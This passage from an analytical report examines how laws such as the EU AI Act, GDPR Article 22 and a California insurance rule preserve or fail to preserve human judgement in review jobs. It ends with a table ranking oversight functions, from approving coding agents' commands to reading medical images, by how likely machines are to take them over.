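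The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. An analyst should check the dates in the latest consolidated text before attributing a change in hiring to the Act. Under either timetable, analysts can learn very little about the Act's effect from 2026 staffing data.

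These duties do not generally require a person to approve each decision. An organisation can often comply by having a few people supervise a system and step in when needed. Remote biometric identification is an exception, because two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, goes further for individual decisions. Since 2018, Article 22 has restricted decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions by contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention. Under regulators' guidance, this intervention must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

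In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the rule on automated decisions just because someone at the lender formally approves or rejects the loan.

California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's own circumstances. This protects medical reviewers' jobs more directly than the AI Act does, but it doesn't protect their judgement unless a regulator can find out what they read before deciding.

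How much human judgement a rule preserves depends on what it specifies. At Meta, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission led to mandatory privacy reviews, according to current and former employees, but people no longer do most of them. Cigna kept doctors in the process, but many of them signed denials without opening the file. Requiring reviewers to have competence and authority is better, although such reviewers can still approve everything. None of the laws described here sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

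Laws that require employers to keep a human reviewer can make labour data less informative, because employment no longer falls when reviewers stop exercising judgement. To detect this, regulators could ask for records of time per case and reversed decisions, and test reviewers with planted errors.

### Ranking the functions

The table ranks functions by how likely machines are to take over the human judgement in a typical case within the next few years. A ranking by job losses would differ, mainly because the law protects some jobs better than the judgement they involve. In that ranking, content moderation would come close to product risk review, since Meta has already replaced half of its human review requests and staff say some teams have lost up to two-thirds of their members (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). The table's order is a judgement based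 on uneven evidence, and the middle positions are the least certain.

| Rank | Function | Main evidence | Confidence | How well labour data would show a decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approving coding agents' commands | An automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and Anthropic has made it the default on several plans | High | Not at all, because people do it as part of other jobs |
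| 2 | Reviewing code | Anthropic's Claude Code team lets machines do most of the reading and aims for at most one person per change | High for that team, moderate elsewhere | Poorly, because engineers keep their jobs and titles |
| 3 | Privacy and product risk review | Meta planned to automate up to 90% of assessments and later cut jobs | Moderate, because the evidence comes from one company | Fairly well, especially in workers' profiles |
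| 4 | Rating and labelling by generalists | Language models already do much of the grading, and some contractors have cut staff | Moderate | Poorly, because of contractors and gig platforms |
| 5 | Credit, benefit and insurance review | Cigna's doctors approved automated denials in seconds, but the law often requires a person | Moderate for routine cases, low for complex ones | Very poorly, because the job can outlast the judgement |
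| 6 | Remote assistance for driverless cars | Waymo has one assistant on duty for about 43 cars, but no public series shows how often they help | Low | Partly, if the data include overseas staff and the size of the fleet |
| 7 | Expert rating and labelling | Specialists' pay is high, and some labels have no cheaper standard than expert agreement | Low, because experts' labels may help to automate their work | Poorly, because much of the work is short-term |
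| 8 | Reading medical images | AI reduced readings by 44% in a large trial, but a radiologist still read every mammogram | Moderate | Poorly, because radiologists have other work and are in short supply |
| 9 | Judging AI safety research | The best model agreed with experts on 60% of proposal pairs, compared with 77% for people | Low, because AI is improving quickly and the test is small | Poorly, because job titles do not separate judging from running experiments |
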